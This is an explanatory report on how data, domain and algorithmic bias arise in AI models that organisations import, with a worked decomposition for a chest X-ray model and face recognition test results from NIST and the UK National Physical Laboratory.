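# Data, domain and algorithmic bias in imported AI models, and the safety and security risks of each

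## What is an imported AI model, and what does it mean to call it biased?

An imported AI model is one that an organisation or country uses but did not build. A Kenyan clinic that reads X-rays with a Korean company's software imports a model. So does an American insurer whose chatbot runs on a model from another American company. Here, "importer" means whoever brings the model into use, which is broader than the word's meaning in EU law.

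Importing is common because training a large model from scratch takes expertise and computing power that few organisations have. An organisation that imports a model also imports its developer's mistakes. Some of these are biases, which are systematic errors that lean in one direction or fall on one group or kind of case. Biases come from training data that misrepresent the world, from differences between the setting the developer had in mind and the one where the model is used, and from design choices in the algorithm. A bias can harm people unintentionally, and an adversary can exploit it.

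### How a developer builds a model

A model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. Large language models have billions of them. The developer starts by collecting training data. For an X-ray model, the data might be 100,000 images, each labelled with a radiologist's diagnosis. For a language model, the data is mostly text from websites, books and program code.

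The developer then picks an objective, a formula for how bad a wrong output is. A typical formula penalises an X-ray model for giving a low probability to the recorded diagnosis, and a language model for giving a low probability to the word that really comes next. Training is a search for the parameters θ that make the average penalty small:

average penalty = (1/n) Σ L(f_θ(x_i), y_i)

Here x_i is one input, such as an image, y_i is its recorded answer, f_θ(x_i) is the model's output, L is the penalty for that output, and n is the number of examples. A program works through the examples in batches and adjusts the parameters slightly after each batch to lower the penalty. Nobody writes a rule for telling pneumonia from a harmless shadow. The formula includes the recorded answers, which may be wrong, but has no term for the places where people will later use the model.

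A language model that has only been through this stage can continue a text but is poor at following instructions. In post-training, the developer trains it further on examples of good answers and on ratings of its own answers by people or other models. Post-training shapes how the model answers, which requests it refuses and which options it tends to choose. At release, the developer decides who gets the model, in what form and with how much documentation. Other companies may use it as a base model and adapt it by fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples.

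### Three ways to import a model

An importer can download a model's weights, use the model over the internet, or buy a product with a model inside. The choice largely determines what the importer can find out about a bias and do about it.

| Route | What the importer can see | What the importer can change | What usually stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloaded weights | The parameters, and every output | The instructions, the software around the model and, through fine-tuning, the parameters | The training data and the ratings behind post-training |
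| Access over the internet | Its own inputs and the outputs that come back | The instructions and any documents it attaches; sometimes fine-tuning, on the supplier's terms | The parameters, the training data, and any filters the supplier adds |
| A vendor's product | The product's results and its manual | Only the settings the vendor offers | All of the above, and sometimes which model is inside |

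The first route depends on open-weight models. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for AI research and policy, defines these as models whose core components are public, so that anyone can download, study and modify them, and run them on their own computers. The weights are a long list of unlabelled numbers, and reading them does not reveal which texts or images produced them. The importer can, however, run any test it likes on a version that will not suddenly change. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods*, written for the United Nations University by Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues (2026), argues that openness is a matter of degree. A model with an open licence can still be out of reach when the data, computing power and skills needed to run it are elsewhere.

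Few importers alter the weights. The venture capital firm Menlo Ventures commissioned a survey of about 400 American business decision-makers in September 2026. *美国企业开源模型账单，89%付给中国AI* (观察者网, 2026), a Chinese account of the results, reports that only 10 per cent of AI developers did any post-training of their own, up from 6 per cent a year before, and that 91 per cent of those relied on outside partners. The other 90 per cent use models as others trained them.

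The importer's software sends a request over the internet through an interface called an API and gets an answer back. The supplier runs the model and can replace it, so the results of a test in March may not hold in June. A government that requires its data to stay in the country still faces this problem. *Sovereign AI* (Singh and Sengupta, 2025), in which two Accenture researchers apply their analysis to India, points out that local storage does not end dependence on foreign APIs and pre-trained models, which can shape how a system works. Open-weight models are often used through an API too. Many companies pay a hosting platform to run the model for them, which gives up part of the control that open weights offer.

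Buying a vendor's product is the most opaque way to import a model, and probably the most common. Companies bought 76 per cent of their AI solutions in 2025 and built the rest, according to a Menlo figure reported by the trade site Aigazine. A product may also contain more than one import. A Chinese news analysis, 凤凰网's *美国AI风投报告，前三名全是中国模型* (2026), reports that the American programming tool Cursor launched its model Composer 2 in March 2026 on top of Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot. A bank whose programmers write code with Composer 2 therefore depends on training decisions by two companies but has a contract with only one. The same analysis reports that Airbnb and DoorDash use Chinese models in their services. *Fears grow over companies’ use of cheaper, potentially dangerous Chinese AI* (Hodge, 2026) describes regulators' worry that companies take on such risks unwittingly.

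Besides secrecy, another problem is that the people who choose models often don't vet them well. Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025), in *AI Safety in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, interviewed 16 people who build software on other people's models, surveyed 86 more and compared their concerns with 874 reported incidents. The developers were highly aware of problems such as biased outputs, but their safety practices were weakest while preparing for and choosing a model, when an importer can still reject it. They also complained of poor documentation and a lack of concrete guidelines. The sample is small, and most of the interviewees came from the public model library Hugging Face. Still, a hospital buying a finished product is unlikely to check a model more carefully than developers who build with AI for a living.

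### How common importing is

The payments company Ramp tracks what its American business customers spend on AI. Its economist Kharazian (2026) found in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* that 56.8 per cent of these customers paid for AI in October 2026, with 44.8 per cent paying Anthropic and 40.6 per cent paying OpenAI. Every customer of those two companies uses a model it did not build, and for customers outside the United States that model is also foreign.

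Figures for the use of Chinese and other open-weight models seem to contradict each other. On OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives developers access to models from dozens of laboratories, open-weight models handled 78 per cent of all tokens (the word fragments in which suppliers measure use) in the week of 23 November 2026. A year earlier the share was 31 per cent, according to OpenRouter's *State of AI, 2026* (2026). Chinese models alone had 55 per cent in the first full week of November, their 28th week in a row ahead of American ones, according to 凤凰网's *狂降95%成本！美国大厂疯狂“白嫖”中国AI，背后真相却让人心酸* (2026). Yet Menlo Ventures' survey, *2026* (2026), puts open models at 19 per cent of enterprise usage and 4 per cent of spending. Fortune (2026) reports that only 6.1 per cent of the AI-buying businesses in Ramp's data paid for platforms that serve such models in July.

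Most of the gap comes from what each source counts. OpenRouter counts tokens, and 79 per cent of its tokens in November came from automated agents, which call a model repeatedly to finish one task and so favour cheap models. Menlo's averages are $0.13 per million tokens for open models and $0.70 for closed ones. Ramp counts companies, and the few companies that use these platforms use AI heavily. In Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs*, these companies' median spending on AI in June was $248 per employee, against $10.59 for the median business that buys AI. Of these companies, 96.4 per cent also paid OpenAI or Anthropic. So a small group of American companies sends a lot of work to open-weight models, on top of the American models it already uses.

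Chinese models make up 89 per cent of what American companies spend on open models, and Kimi alone makes up 61 per cent, according to *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍！* (岳, 2026), a Chinese newspaper's account of the Menlo survey. The 89 per cent figure is widely quoted and easy to misread. Open models receive only 4 per cent of all spending on models, so the Chinese share of the total is about 3.6 per cent. Menlo is also an investor in Anthropic, whose growing market share the same survey reports. Ramp's figure is flawed too, because it includes companies that use the platforms for American open models and misses any company that runs downloaded weights on its own machines or buys a product with a Chinese model inside.

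Some companies adopt imported models to save money. 凤凰网 reports that Lindy, a San Francisco start-up with 25 employees, changed its default model from Anthropic's Claude to DeepSeek-V4 in June 2026 and says its model running costs fell by about 95 per cent. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase made two Chinese models the default for its engineers and cut its AI spending by almost half.

Download counts support the same conclusion, though less precisely. Hugging Face (2026) attributes 41 per cent of a year's downloads from its library to Chinese models. A Stanford analysis summarised by The Decoder found only 17.1 per cent for Chinese developers, against 15.8 per cent for American ones, between August 2024 and August 2025. The two counts cover different periods and may also differ in how they treat the many models whose makers have no clear home country. The direction is not in dispute. Lambert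 and Brand (2026) date the Chinese lead over American open models to the summer of 2025 and find that it has widened since. However, a download does not prove that anyone used the model.

There is less evidence for Africa and South Asia. The app of the Chinese company DeepSeek was the most downloaded in 140 markets, including India, in the weeks after its release, according to the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. Alibaba advertises its Qwen3 models as supporting 119 languages and dialects, including Bengali and Urdu, while Meta's Llama 4 supports twelve. Carnegie questions whether the models are much better in those languages or just marketed more boldly, so an importer in Dhaka would have to test them itself.

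Governments also import AI models, though the evidence for this comes from plans and policies rather than counts. The United Arab Emirates has partnered with Microsoft in its bid to become the first fully "AI-native" government by 2027. India is putting about $1.14 billion into domestic computing and models, but Singh and Sengupta still rate its control over models as weaker than its position in data or computing. In Africa, the more pressing gap may be in testing. Orembo (2026), in *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms*, argues that countries unable to evaluate imported systems must rely on evidence from elsewhere, which rarely covers their own languages and institutions.

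### Bias is not the same as unfairness

Suppose a model predicts how many days each patient will stay in hospital. The error is the prediction minus the actual stay. If the errors are +3, −2, −3 and +2 days, they average zero, so the model is imprecise but shows no bias. If they are +2, +1, +2 and +3 days, the model is biased because it overestimates by an average of 2 days, and collecting more cases will not make that error cancel out.

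An average over all patients can hide a bias. If the model predicts one day too many for young patients and one day too few for old ones, and the ward has equal numbers of each, the average error is zero even though the predictions are systematically wrong for both groups. A model that answers yes or no can be checked for bias by comparing how often it makes each kind of mistake in each group, such as the share of pneumonia cases it misses in children and in adults.

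All of this assumes there is a correct answer to compare with, as there is when a model translates the name of a drug. There is no correct answer to which party would govern better, so calling a model biased on that question can only mean that its answers consistently lean away from some reference, such as the spread of opinion in the country concerned. Anyone who calls a language model politically biased should say which reference they are using.

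Calling a model unfair is a moral judgement that it treats someone worse than they are owed. Unfairness often accompanies bias, but either can occur alone. A model that overestimates the maize harvest by a tenth on every farm is biased, but it wrongs nobody if the only result is that a grain company rents too much storage. Orembo lists among the harms of AI an automated welfare system that allows no appeal. Such a system would be unfair to the people under it even if its decisions contained no statistical error. A credit model can predict defaults accurately and still shut out people who are poor because of past discrimination. An importer can look for bias by comparing outputs with outcomes, but no accuracy test will settle whether the use of the model is fair.

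### Safety risk and security risk

A safety risk is a risk of harm that nobody intends. A security risk is the risk that an adversary plants, discovers or exploits a weakness. Usage varies, and Gao and colleagues count both under "AI safety". The two call for different defences because tests on ordinary cases reveal accidental failures, but an adversary looks for cases that the tests left out.

Errors in machine translation can be a safety risk. A United Nations scientific panel on AI, whose preliminary report Orembo discusses, describes systems that translated "antibiotics" as "insecticides". The error was unintentional, but a patient who followed the resulting instructions could die.

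Security risks can arise when, for example, a customs service imports a model to spot prohibited goods in X-rays of parcels. Somebody could tamper with the weights before the customs service downloads them, so that the model clears any parcel with a certain pattern on the label. An adversary may also be able to exploit a bias that nobody planted. If the model was never trained on a kind of packaging common in the importing country and tends to miss what is inside it, dangerous goods will sometimes get through by accident. A smuggler who notices will start using that packaging on purpose, which makes the bias a security risk too. Importers also risk losing access to a foreign model and leaking their users' data to its supplier, but those risks don't come from bias.

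## How can bias from the data, the domain and the algorithm be told apart?

Two models can show the same bias for different reasons, and a fix that works for one may not help the other. *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm throughout the Machine Learning Life Cycle* (Suresh and Guttag, 2021) illustrates this with two imaginary colleagues. One trains a model on hospital records to detect heart attacks and finds that it misses more of them in women than in men. She adds records of women who had heart attacks and retrains the model, and its results for women improve. The other trains a model to judge job applicants from their CVs, using ratings that people gave to earlier applicants, and finds that it rarely recommends women. He also collects many more examples of women, but the model behaves as before because the new examples have the same kind of ratings that taught it to mark women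 down.

The heart-attack model had data bias, which arises because the training data misrepresent the population or facts the developer wanted them to represent. The hiring model had algorithmic bias in the narrow sense, which covers only design choices such as the objective, the quantity a model predicts, and the threshold (the score above which its output counts as a positive). Its designer wanted to know who would do the job well but chose to predict people's ratings. An importer, unlike either colleague, moves a model to a new place and so also has to deal with domain bias, which arises because the setting of use (the target domain) differs from the setting the developer built the model for (the source domain).

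### Earlier classifications

In 1996, before most software learned from data, Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum divided bias in computer systems into three categories. Pre-existing bias comes from society or from the people who commission a system. Technical bias comes from the limits of the technology and from how designers turn human matters into formal rules. Emergent bias appears only once people use the finished system, for instance because they differ from the users it was designed for. Friedman and Nissenbaum counted a systematic error as bias only if it was also unfair, so a harvest forecast that is 10% too high on every farm would not qualify.

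Danks and London (2017), in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, use the word more neutrally, for any deviation from a standard. The standard may be statistical, moral or legal, and a model can meet one while failing another. They distinguish five sources:

- Training data bias. A company wants a self-driving car for the whole United States but trains it only in Pittsburgh, so the car learns Pittsburgh's driving habits.
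- Focus bias. A model uses information that it should not, such as a characteristic the law protects, or ignores information that would have made it more accurate.
- Processing bias. The learning method itself leans in some direction. Statisticians often choose such a method on purpose, because it gives steadier results on small samples.
- Transfer context bias. Someone puts the American car on British roads, where people drive on the left, or moves a system from a research hospital to a rural clinic.
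- Interpretation bias. A user takes the output to mean something it doesn't, a problem that belongs with the wider question of how people trust models.

Later writers have shortened this list in different ways. *Bias and Discrimination in AI* (Ferrer, van Nuenen and colleagues, 2020) groups the five sources into bias in modelling, training and usage, which comes closest to the division into algorithm, data and domain. *AI for a Planet Under Pressure* (Galaz, Schewenius and colleagues, 2025), a report on AI in sustainability research, keeps training data, transfer context and interpretation but leaves out the two sources that come from the design. Its example of transfer is a model that suits a large, data-rich industrial farm but gives poor results on a small one.

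Another approach is to look for where bias can enter at each stage of a model's life. *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) lists six sources of bias. Historical bias arises when data accurately reflect an unjust world. Representation bias comes from having too few examples of some group, and measurement bias from using a poor proxy for the thing of interest. Aggregation bias comes from fitting one model to groups that need different ones. Evaluation bias comes from testing on unrepresentative cases, and deployment bias from using a model for a purpose it does not suit. The 2021 version adds learning bias, where a modelling choice such as the objective widens the gap in performance between groups.

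*Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues, 2022), published by the American standards agency NIST, divides bias differently, into systemic bias (from institutions and their habits), human bias (from the way people think) and statistical or computational bias. Data, domain and algorithmic bias all fall into the last category. Domain bias has no category of its own, though the description of statistical bias mentions algorithms that learn from one type of data and cannot extrapolate beyond it. NIST says the final version differs from the draft mainly in stressing that bias comes from society as well as from data and algorithms.

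| Classification | Data bias | Domain bias | Algorithmic bias | Outside the three kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friedman and Nissenbaum | Pre-existing, if prejudice distorts the records | Emergent | Technical | Pre-existing, if the records are accurate |
| Danks and London | Training data | Transfer context | Focus, processing | Interpretation |
| Suresh and Guttag | Representation (poor sampling), measurement (faulty records) | Representation (a different population) | Learning, aggregation, measurement (choice of what to predict) | Historical, evaluation, deployment |
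| Schwartz and colleagues | Statistical or computational | Statistical or computational | Statistical or computational | Systemic, human |

Some categories of bias don't match the division into data, domain and algorithmic bias. Representation bias covers a dataset collected through smartphone apps, which misses older and poorer people, and also a dataset that describes Boston accurately but is applied to Indianapolis. An importer has to separate the two, because more accurate data about Boston wouldn't help in Indianapolis. Measurement bias also covers two problems. If doctors fail to diagnose a disease in one group of patients, the records are false, but if a developer uses arrests as a stand-in for crimes, every arrest record may be correct and the problem is the decision to measure crime by arrests.

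Sorting bias into these three kinds also leaves out some problems. In 2018 women ran 5 per cent of the Fortune 500 companies, and Suresh and Guttag ask whether an image search for "CEO" should show the same proportion. A search engine that did so would make no statistical error, so none of the three kinds would apply, but people might reasonably object to the result. Schwartz and colleagues would add the decision to use AI at all, which an organisation may make because it assumes every problem has a technical answer.

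The source of bias is harder to identify when the data correctly represent a small group. If 5 per cent of the adults in a population are pregnant, a perfect sample of those adults will contain 5 per cent pregnant people, and a model may still do worse for them because it has few examples to learn from. Collecting more examples would probably help, even though the data were accurate. The problem could be called a fault of the data or of a design that gives rare cases too little weight, and this choice is part of a wider dispute about algorithmic bias.

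### Three tests on one X-ray model

Suppose a health ministry buys a model from a foreign company to score chest X-rays, and the ministry's clinics move patients with high scores to the front of the queue. The company trained the model on records from several large city hospitals. Those hospitals treat many children but keep the children's X-rays in a separate archive, so the training set included few of them. The ministry's clinics have older machines that produce greyer images, and lung disease is rarer among their patients. The company also trained the model to predict whether a doctor had referred the patient to a specialist, because the hospitals recorded referrals more reliably than illness.

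After some months, nurses report that the model has missed sick patients. One missed child is not enough to show bias, so the ministry first needs enough cases to see a pattern. *Pseudo AI Bias* (Zhai and Krajcik, 2022) objects that critics often cite a single shocking error as proof of bias without showing that it is systematic. Once the ministry has found a pattern, three tests can trace the cause, each of which changes one thing and keeps the rest the same.

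One test is to correct only the data. The company adds children's X-rays until the training set matches the hospitals' patients, then retrains the same design. Errors that disappear came from the data. In this case, the model should miss fewer sick children in both the hospitals and the clinics.

Testers run the purchased model, unaltered, on patients in its original setting, the city hospitals. Errors that occur in the clinics but not in the hospitals came from the domain. For example, the model might raise false alarms in the clinics because it mistakes a grey image for a cloudy lung.

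**The company changes only the design.** It retrains the model on the same patients and X-rays to predict illness, based on later diagnoses, instead of referrals. Errors that disappear came from the algorithm. For example, hospital doctors may have treated mild pneumonia themselves without referring the patients. The original model would then have learned to give such patients low scores, which predicted referrals correctly but missed the illness.

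Changing one thing at a time works because training is a sequence of steps. Suresh and Guttag describe it as a chain of functions that select people from a population, turn them into recorded measurements and labels, learn a model, and turn the model's output into a decision. Collecting data on more people changes only the selection step. The new people are still measured in the same faulty way, which is why more data did not help the man with the hiring model.

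An importer can seldom run all three tests. Ferrer and colleagues point out that people checking a model for bias usually cannot see its training data, which privacy rules protect, or its code, which is a trade secret, and may not know where the model will be used. The ministry at least knows its own clinics, but it cannot retrain the model on corrected data or tell from the weights that the children were missing from the training data.

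The ministry can make rough comparisons instead. Clinics that own a newer machine can compare its results with those from the old ones, on similar patients. A gap between children and adults on the same machine would suggest bias from the data but wouldn't prove it, because some groups are harder to read in any X-ray. Zhai and Krajcik give the example of breast tissue, which can hide the organs behind it and so make a model less accurate for women. The ministry can also ask for a sample of the hospitals' cases that records both referrals and illness. If the scores follow referrals closely and illness only loosely, the company probably chose the wrong thing to predict.

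### Putting a number on each kind

The tests lead to a way of dividing a model's errors among the three kinds. Count an error whenever the model is wrong about what the user cares about, in this case illness, whatever the company trained it to predict. Let R_S be the share of patients a model gets wrong in the source domain, the city hospitals, and R_T the share it gets wrong in the target domain, the clinics. The calculation compares four models:

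- h is the imported model.
- c is what the same design would learn from faithful data, with the right number of children.
- s is the best possible model for the hospitals.
- t is the best possible model for the clinics.

Even t makes mistakes, because some X-rays do not contain enough information to settle whether the patient is ill. The errors worth explaining are those that h makes beyond this minimum, R_T(h) − R_T(t). Adding R_S(h), R_S(c) and R_S(s) and subtracting them again leaves the total unchanged but lets it fall into parts:

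R_T(h) − R_T(t) = [R_S(h) − R_S(c)] + [R_S(c) − R_S(s)] + [R_T(h) − R_S(h)] + [R_S(s) − R_T(t)]

The data part is R_S(h) − R_S(c), since h and c have the same design and work in the same place. The algorithm part is R_S(c) − R_S(s), the remaining gap between the design and the best possible model when the data are faithful. The domain part is the sum of the other two terms. The term R_T(h) − R_S(h) is the rise in the imported model's error after the move. The term R_S(s) − R_T(t) corrects that rise because X-rays may be harder or easier to read in the clinics, even for the best possible model.

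Suppose the imported model gets 10 per cent of patients wrong in the hospitals and 22 per cent in the clinics. The same design trained on faithful data would get 7 per cent wrong in the hospitals. The best possible models would get 5 per cent wrong in the hospitals and 6 per cent in the clinics.

| Part | Calculation | Excess error |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 0.10 − 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Algorithm | 0.07 − 0.05 | 0.02 |
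| Domain | (0.22 − 0.10) + (0.05 − 0.06) | 0.11 |
| Total | 0.22 − 0.06 | 0.16 |

For every 1,000 patients in the clinics, the model gets 220 wrong and the best possible model would get 60 wrong. Of the 160 extra errors, by this accounting, 30 come from the data, 20 from the algorithm and 110 from the domain. Some of these may be random errors rather than bias. The ministry could check this by counting errors separately for children and adults, and by counting missed illnesses separately from false alarms.

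The ministry can measure only some of these quantities itself. It can find R_T(h) by checking the model's scores against its own patients' later diagnoses, but it depends on the company for R_S(h), and the company's test cases may share the faults of its training data. Suresh and Guttag cite an example from commercial face analysis, where dark-skinned women made up only 7.4 per cent of Adience and 4.4 per cent of IJB-A, two common benchmarks, so a system could fail badly on dark-skinned women and still score well. If the X-ray company's test set also lacks children, the company might report an error rate of 7 per cent in its brochure instead of 10. The ministry would then see a rise of 15 points after the move instead of 12, and would blame the domain for 3 points that came from the data.

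The error of model c is harder to measure, because someone has to build a corrected dataset and repeat the training, which normally only the developer can do. Nobody can observe the best possible models, but the best competing product, or a panel of specialists reading the same images, gives a rough idea of how well they could perform.

The split also depends on the order in which the parts are measured. The calculation above measures the faults of the data and the design in the hospitals, then assigns to the domain whatever error the move adds. Measuring those faults in the clinics is equally legitimate. Suppose c would get 14 per cent wrong there and s would get 8 per cent wrong. The data part is then 0.22 − 0.14 = 0.08, the algorithm part is 0.14 − 0.08 = 0.06, and the domain part is 0.08 − 0.06 = 0.02. The total is still 0.16, but the domain part is now the smallest instead of the largest.

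The model is the same in both calculations. If the clinics see proportionally more children than the hospitals do, the missing images cause more errors there. The data and the domain jointly cause these extra errors. Measuring in the hospitals counts them as domain bias, while measuring in the clinics counts them as data bias. The hospital measurement is better for judging the company's work in its original setting. The clinic measurement is more useful to the ministry because it shows how much each repair would help its own patients. A claim that "most of the bias comes from the domain" therefore means little unless its author says where the bias was measured.

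### Is domain bias the user's mistake?

Zhai and Krajcik argue that much of what people call AI bias is not bias. Algorithms predict best on cases close to their training data, so Zhai and Krajcik regard applying a model to other cases as misuse, and the resulting errors as avoidable. One of their examples is a chatbot trained in English. If a Chinese speaker asks it "Have you eaten?" to mean "How are you?", it takes the question literally. They think the user should have expected English conventions. They worry that blaming the technology in such cases spreads needless fear and keeps people from its benefits.

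If a clinic uses a model on infants when the manual says "adults only", the clinic is at fault, and it could have prevented the harm without a redesign of the model. Danks and London concede that transfer context bias is arguably the user's and not the algorithm's. They keep the category because many cases that people describe as algorithmic bias have this cause.

But the objection confuses the cause of an error with the blame for it. The X-ray model makes systematic errors on grey images whether or not the ministry should have known better, and patients need someone to find out why. Users can respect a model's limits only if the developer knows and states them. The developers whom Gao and colleagues interviewed complained of poor documentation, and some suppliers advertise very broad uses. A customer who writes in Bengali to a model advertised as supporting Bengali is not misusing it.

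A model can stop fitting its setting without any action by the user. Galaz and colleagues note that models built on historical ecological conditions may fail as ecosystems shift. A farmer could buy a model that suits the farm, but some years later the farm may no longer resemble the one in the training data.

Zhai and Krajcik also apply their argument to design. An American health system used a risk score based on patients' past medical expenses, and Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. They say doctors misread a measure of expense as a measure of illness. But they also report that changing what the model predicts reduced the bias, so by the third test the bias is algorithmic. Their proposals, which include certifying users and writing guidance for each user group, would help with known limits but would not have shown the ministry that its model predicted referrals.

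### Do the kinds interact too much to separate?

The boundary between data bias and domain bias, which Danks and London call a fine line, depends on what the developer intended. When an American car fails in Britain, the cause is biased training data if the company meant the car for use worldwide, but a transfer problem if it meant the car only for the United States. Suresh and Guttag give the example of ImageNet, a set of 1.2 million labelled pictures that its makers intended to cover all natural images. About 45 per cent of the pictures came from the United States, 1 per cent from China and 2.1 per cent from India, and a model trained on them did worse at recognising a bridegroom in pictures from Pakistan or India. Given the makers' aim, this is data bias, though it would be domain bias if they had called ImageNet a collection of American photographs.

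Whether an error counts as data bias or domain bias can therefore depend on a sentence in a brochure. The distinction helps an importer judge who should deal with the error. If the X-ray company sold its model "for clinics everywhere", its training data should have included grey images from old machines, and the ministry has grounds to ask the company to fix the model. If it sold the model for modern hospitals, the ministry probably has to adapt the model or buy different machines.

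A single error can also have overlapping causes. Suresh and Guttag cite research by Hooker and colleagues showing that compressing a model to make it smaller can widen performance gaps, because a model with little capacity keeps what it has learned about common cases and loses the rare ones. Suppose the ministry's clinics run a compressed version of the X-ray model on old laptops, and it gets 20 per cent of children's X-rays wrong. Either adding children's images or going back to the full-sized model cuts this to 12 per cent, and doing both cuts it to 10 per cent. Whichever repair comes first removes 8 points and the other removes 2. Averaging the two orders would credit each cause with 5 points, which neither repair removes in either order. A practical approach is to make the cheaper repair first and then check whether the other is still worth its cost.

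Biases can also cancel out. Danks and London observe that a developer who knows the direction of a fault in the data can build an opposite one into the algorithm. Suppose the company knew that the hospitals' records missed a quarter of all illness, and lowered the threshold so that the model would flag more patients. If somebody later corrected the records but left the threshold alone, the model would flag too many. In the accounting above, the data part would be negative, because better data had made the model worse. An importer who persuades a supplier to fix one fault should therefore test the whole model again, because that fault may have been offsetting another.

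## What harm does biased training data do?

When a model makes too many mistakes, its developer usually looks for more training data, which reduces random error but not bias. Random error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of records, so a hundred times as many records make it ten times smaller. But if clinics overlook a quarter of all cases of a disease, their records will understate how common it is, and more records from the same clinics will only make that wrong estimate look more precise.

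### Why more of the same data does not help

Some groups are missing or nearly missing from the data. Collecting more data from a source that omits a group will not add that group. If the source covers the group thinly, collecting more adds some examples, which helps a little, but the group still has little influence on training, which minimises the average penalty over all examples. For example, if a set of faces is 98 per cent European and 2 per cent East African, some adjustment of the parameters might lower the penalty by 0.01 on each European face and raise it by 0.4 on each East African one. The average penalty would change by −(0.98 × 0.01) + (0.02 × 0.4) = −0.0018, so training favours the adjustment, whether the set holds a thousand faces or a hundred million. A large model can often learn both groups well and avoid the trade-off, but minimising the average penalty does not require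 it to.

Labels often record what somebody decided, which may be wrong. Suppose 4 per cent of benefit claims are fraudulent in both the north and the south of a city, but inspectors check 20 per cent of northern claims and only 5 per cent of southern ones. They catch every fraudulent claim they check, and the files list all other claims as honest. The files then show fraud in 0.8 per cent of northern claims and 0.2 per cent of southern ones. A model trained on them will rate northern claims as four times as likely to be fraudulent, and adding ten more years of files will not change that ratio. If inspectors start using the model to choose which claims to check, the next set of files will be even more skewed. Checking a random sample of claims from both halves of the city would correct the model with far fewer records.

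Measurements can be faulty too. NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, a page on the agency's continuing tests of face recognition, describes photographs that under-expose dark skin or over-expose fair skin, and cameras that capture very tall or very short people's faces at an angle because nobody adjusts them. NIST is discussing the photographs that a finished system compares, but training photographs from the same cameras would have the same faults. Collecting more photographs from the same camera won't supply the detail lost to under-exposure.

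A language model's training text can over-represent one point of view. If every newspaper in a language praises the government, a model trained on them is likely to praise it too when writing in that language, and adding more pages from those newspapers won't correct the bias. Text that comes mostly from one country has a milder effect, making that country's laws and institutions the default. A chatbot may then give a patient medical advice based on another country's guidelines.

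### Face recognition bought from foreign vendors

Police forces and border agencies usually buy face recognition software rather than write their own. The software turns each face into a list of numbers, compares two lists and produces a similarity score. It reports a match if the score reaches a threshold. A false positive is a match between pictures of two different people, and a false negative is a failure to match two pictures of the same person.

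The largest public test of how these errors vary between groups is *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, by Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) at NIST. They ran 189 mostly commercial algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. The photographs came from American mugshots, visa applications, applications for immigration benefits, and border crossings.

False negatives usually differed between groups by a factor of less than 3, while false positives often differed by a factor of 10 and sometimes by more than 100. In the good-quality immigration photographs, false positives were most common among people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia and least common among Eastern Europeans. In the mugshots, they were most common among American Indians. Most algorithms produced two to five times as many false positives for women as for men. False positives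 were also more common among children and old people than among the middle-aged.

The errors varied partly with the country where an algorithm was developed. Several algorithms from China had low false positive rates on East Asian faces, sometimes lower than on white faces. Phillips, Jiang and colleagues had already reported a similar result in *An Other-Race Effect for Face Recognition Algorithms*. They combined eight Western algorithms into one and five East Asian algorithms into another, and each combination did better on faces from its own region.

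The usual explanation is that developers train mostly on local faces, which are the easiest to get. The Chinese results support this because all the algorithms processed the same photographs. If poor photography or a real similarity between faces were the whole cause, the pattern should not reverse when the developer changes. But Grother and colleagues trained no algorithms and did not try to explain their results. They use a developer's location only as a proxy for the make-up of its training data, and developers in different countries may also test and tune their products on different faces. NIST now says under-representation in training data can cause false positives, but this does not show that it did so in any given product.

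A buyer can't judge an algorithm's bias by the vendor's nationality. False positives were more common among women wherever the developer was based. Grother and colleagues could detect no difference in false positives between groups for some database-search algorithms, including ones from Idemia and NEC. They advise system owners to measure their own algorithm on their own images.

### The algorithm used by British police

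British police mainly use facial recognition software from NEC (Japan), Cognitec (Germany) and Idemia (France), according to POST, the British parliament's office for science and technology. Cognitec's product searches the Police National Database, which holds millions of custody photographs. An officer submits a picture of an unknown suspect, perhaps from a security camera, and gets back a list of the people in the database who look most like the suspect. POST counts 252,798 of these retrospective searches in England and Wales in 2024.

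The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports a test of this product for the Home Office, the British interior ministry. The laboratory used photographs of 401 volunteers, most from agencies for actors and extras and the rest from the police cadets. It searched for them among about 180,000 custody photographs, with equal numbers for each combination of sex and three ethnic groups. In 3,513 searches, the database held another photograph of the volunteer. In another 3,914 it did not, so any match would be false.

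With no threshold, the right person ranked first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. But a system with no threshold always suggests somebody, even when the suspect is not in the database. The table shows the results, in per cent, when the software suggested only people whose scores reached a threshold.

| Person searched for | False positives at 0.70 | False positives at 0.80 | False positives at 0.90 | Correct matches at 0.90 |
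|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 48.0 | 3.0 | 0.0 | 96.9 |
| Asian men | 38.6 | 5.3 | 0.0 | 99.0 |
| Black women | 71.6 | 9.9 | 0.0 | 90.1 |
| Black men | 26.8 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 83.0 |
| White women | 14.9 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 92.1 |
| White men | 8.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 90.5 |
| Everyone | 32.6 | 2.7 | 0.0 | 91.9 |

At a threshold of 0.80, a thousand searches for Black women who are not in the database would produce about 99 false leads, against about one for white women. The ratio of nearly 100 is imprecise because the test included only 60 Black women and recorded hardly any errors for white women. The false positive rate of 9.9 per cent for Black women has a standard error of 2.6 points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to 15 per cent, and even 5 per cent would be far above the rate for white women. At 0.90 the false positives disappear, but the software misses more Black people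 than white or Asian people.

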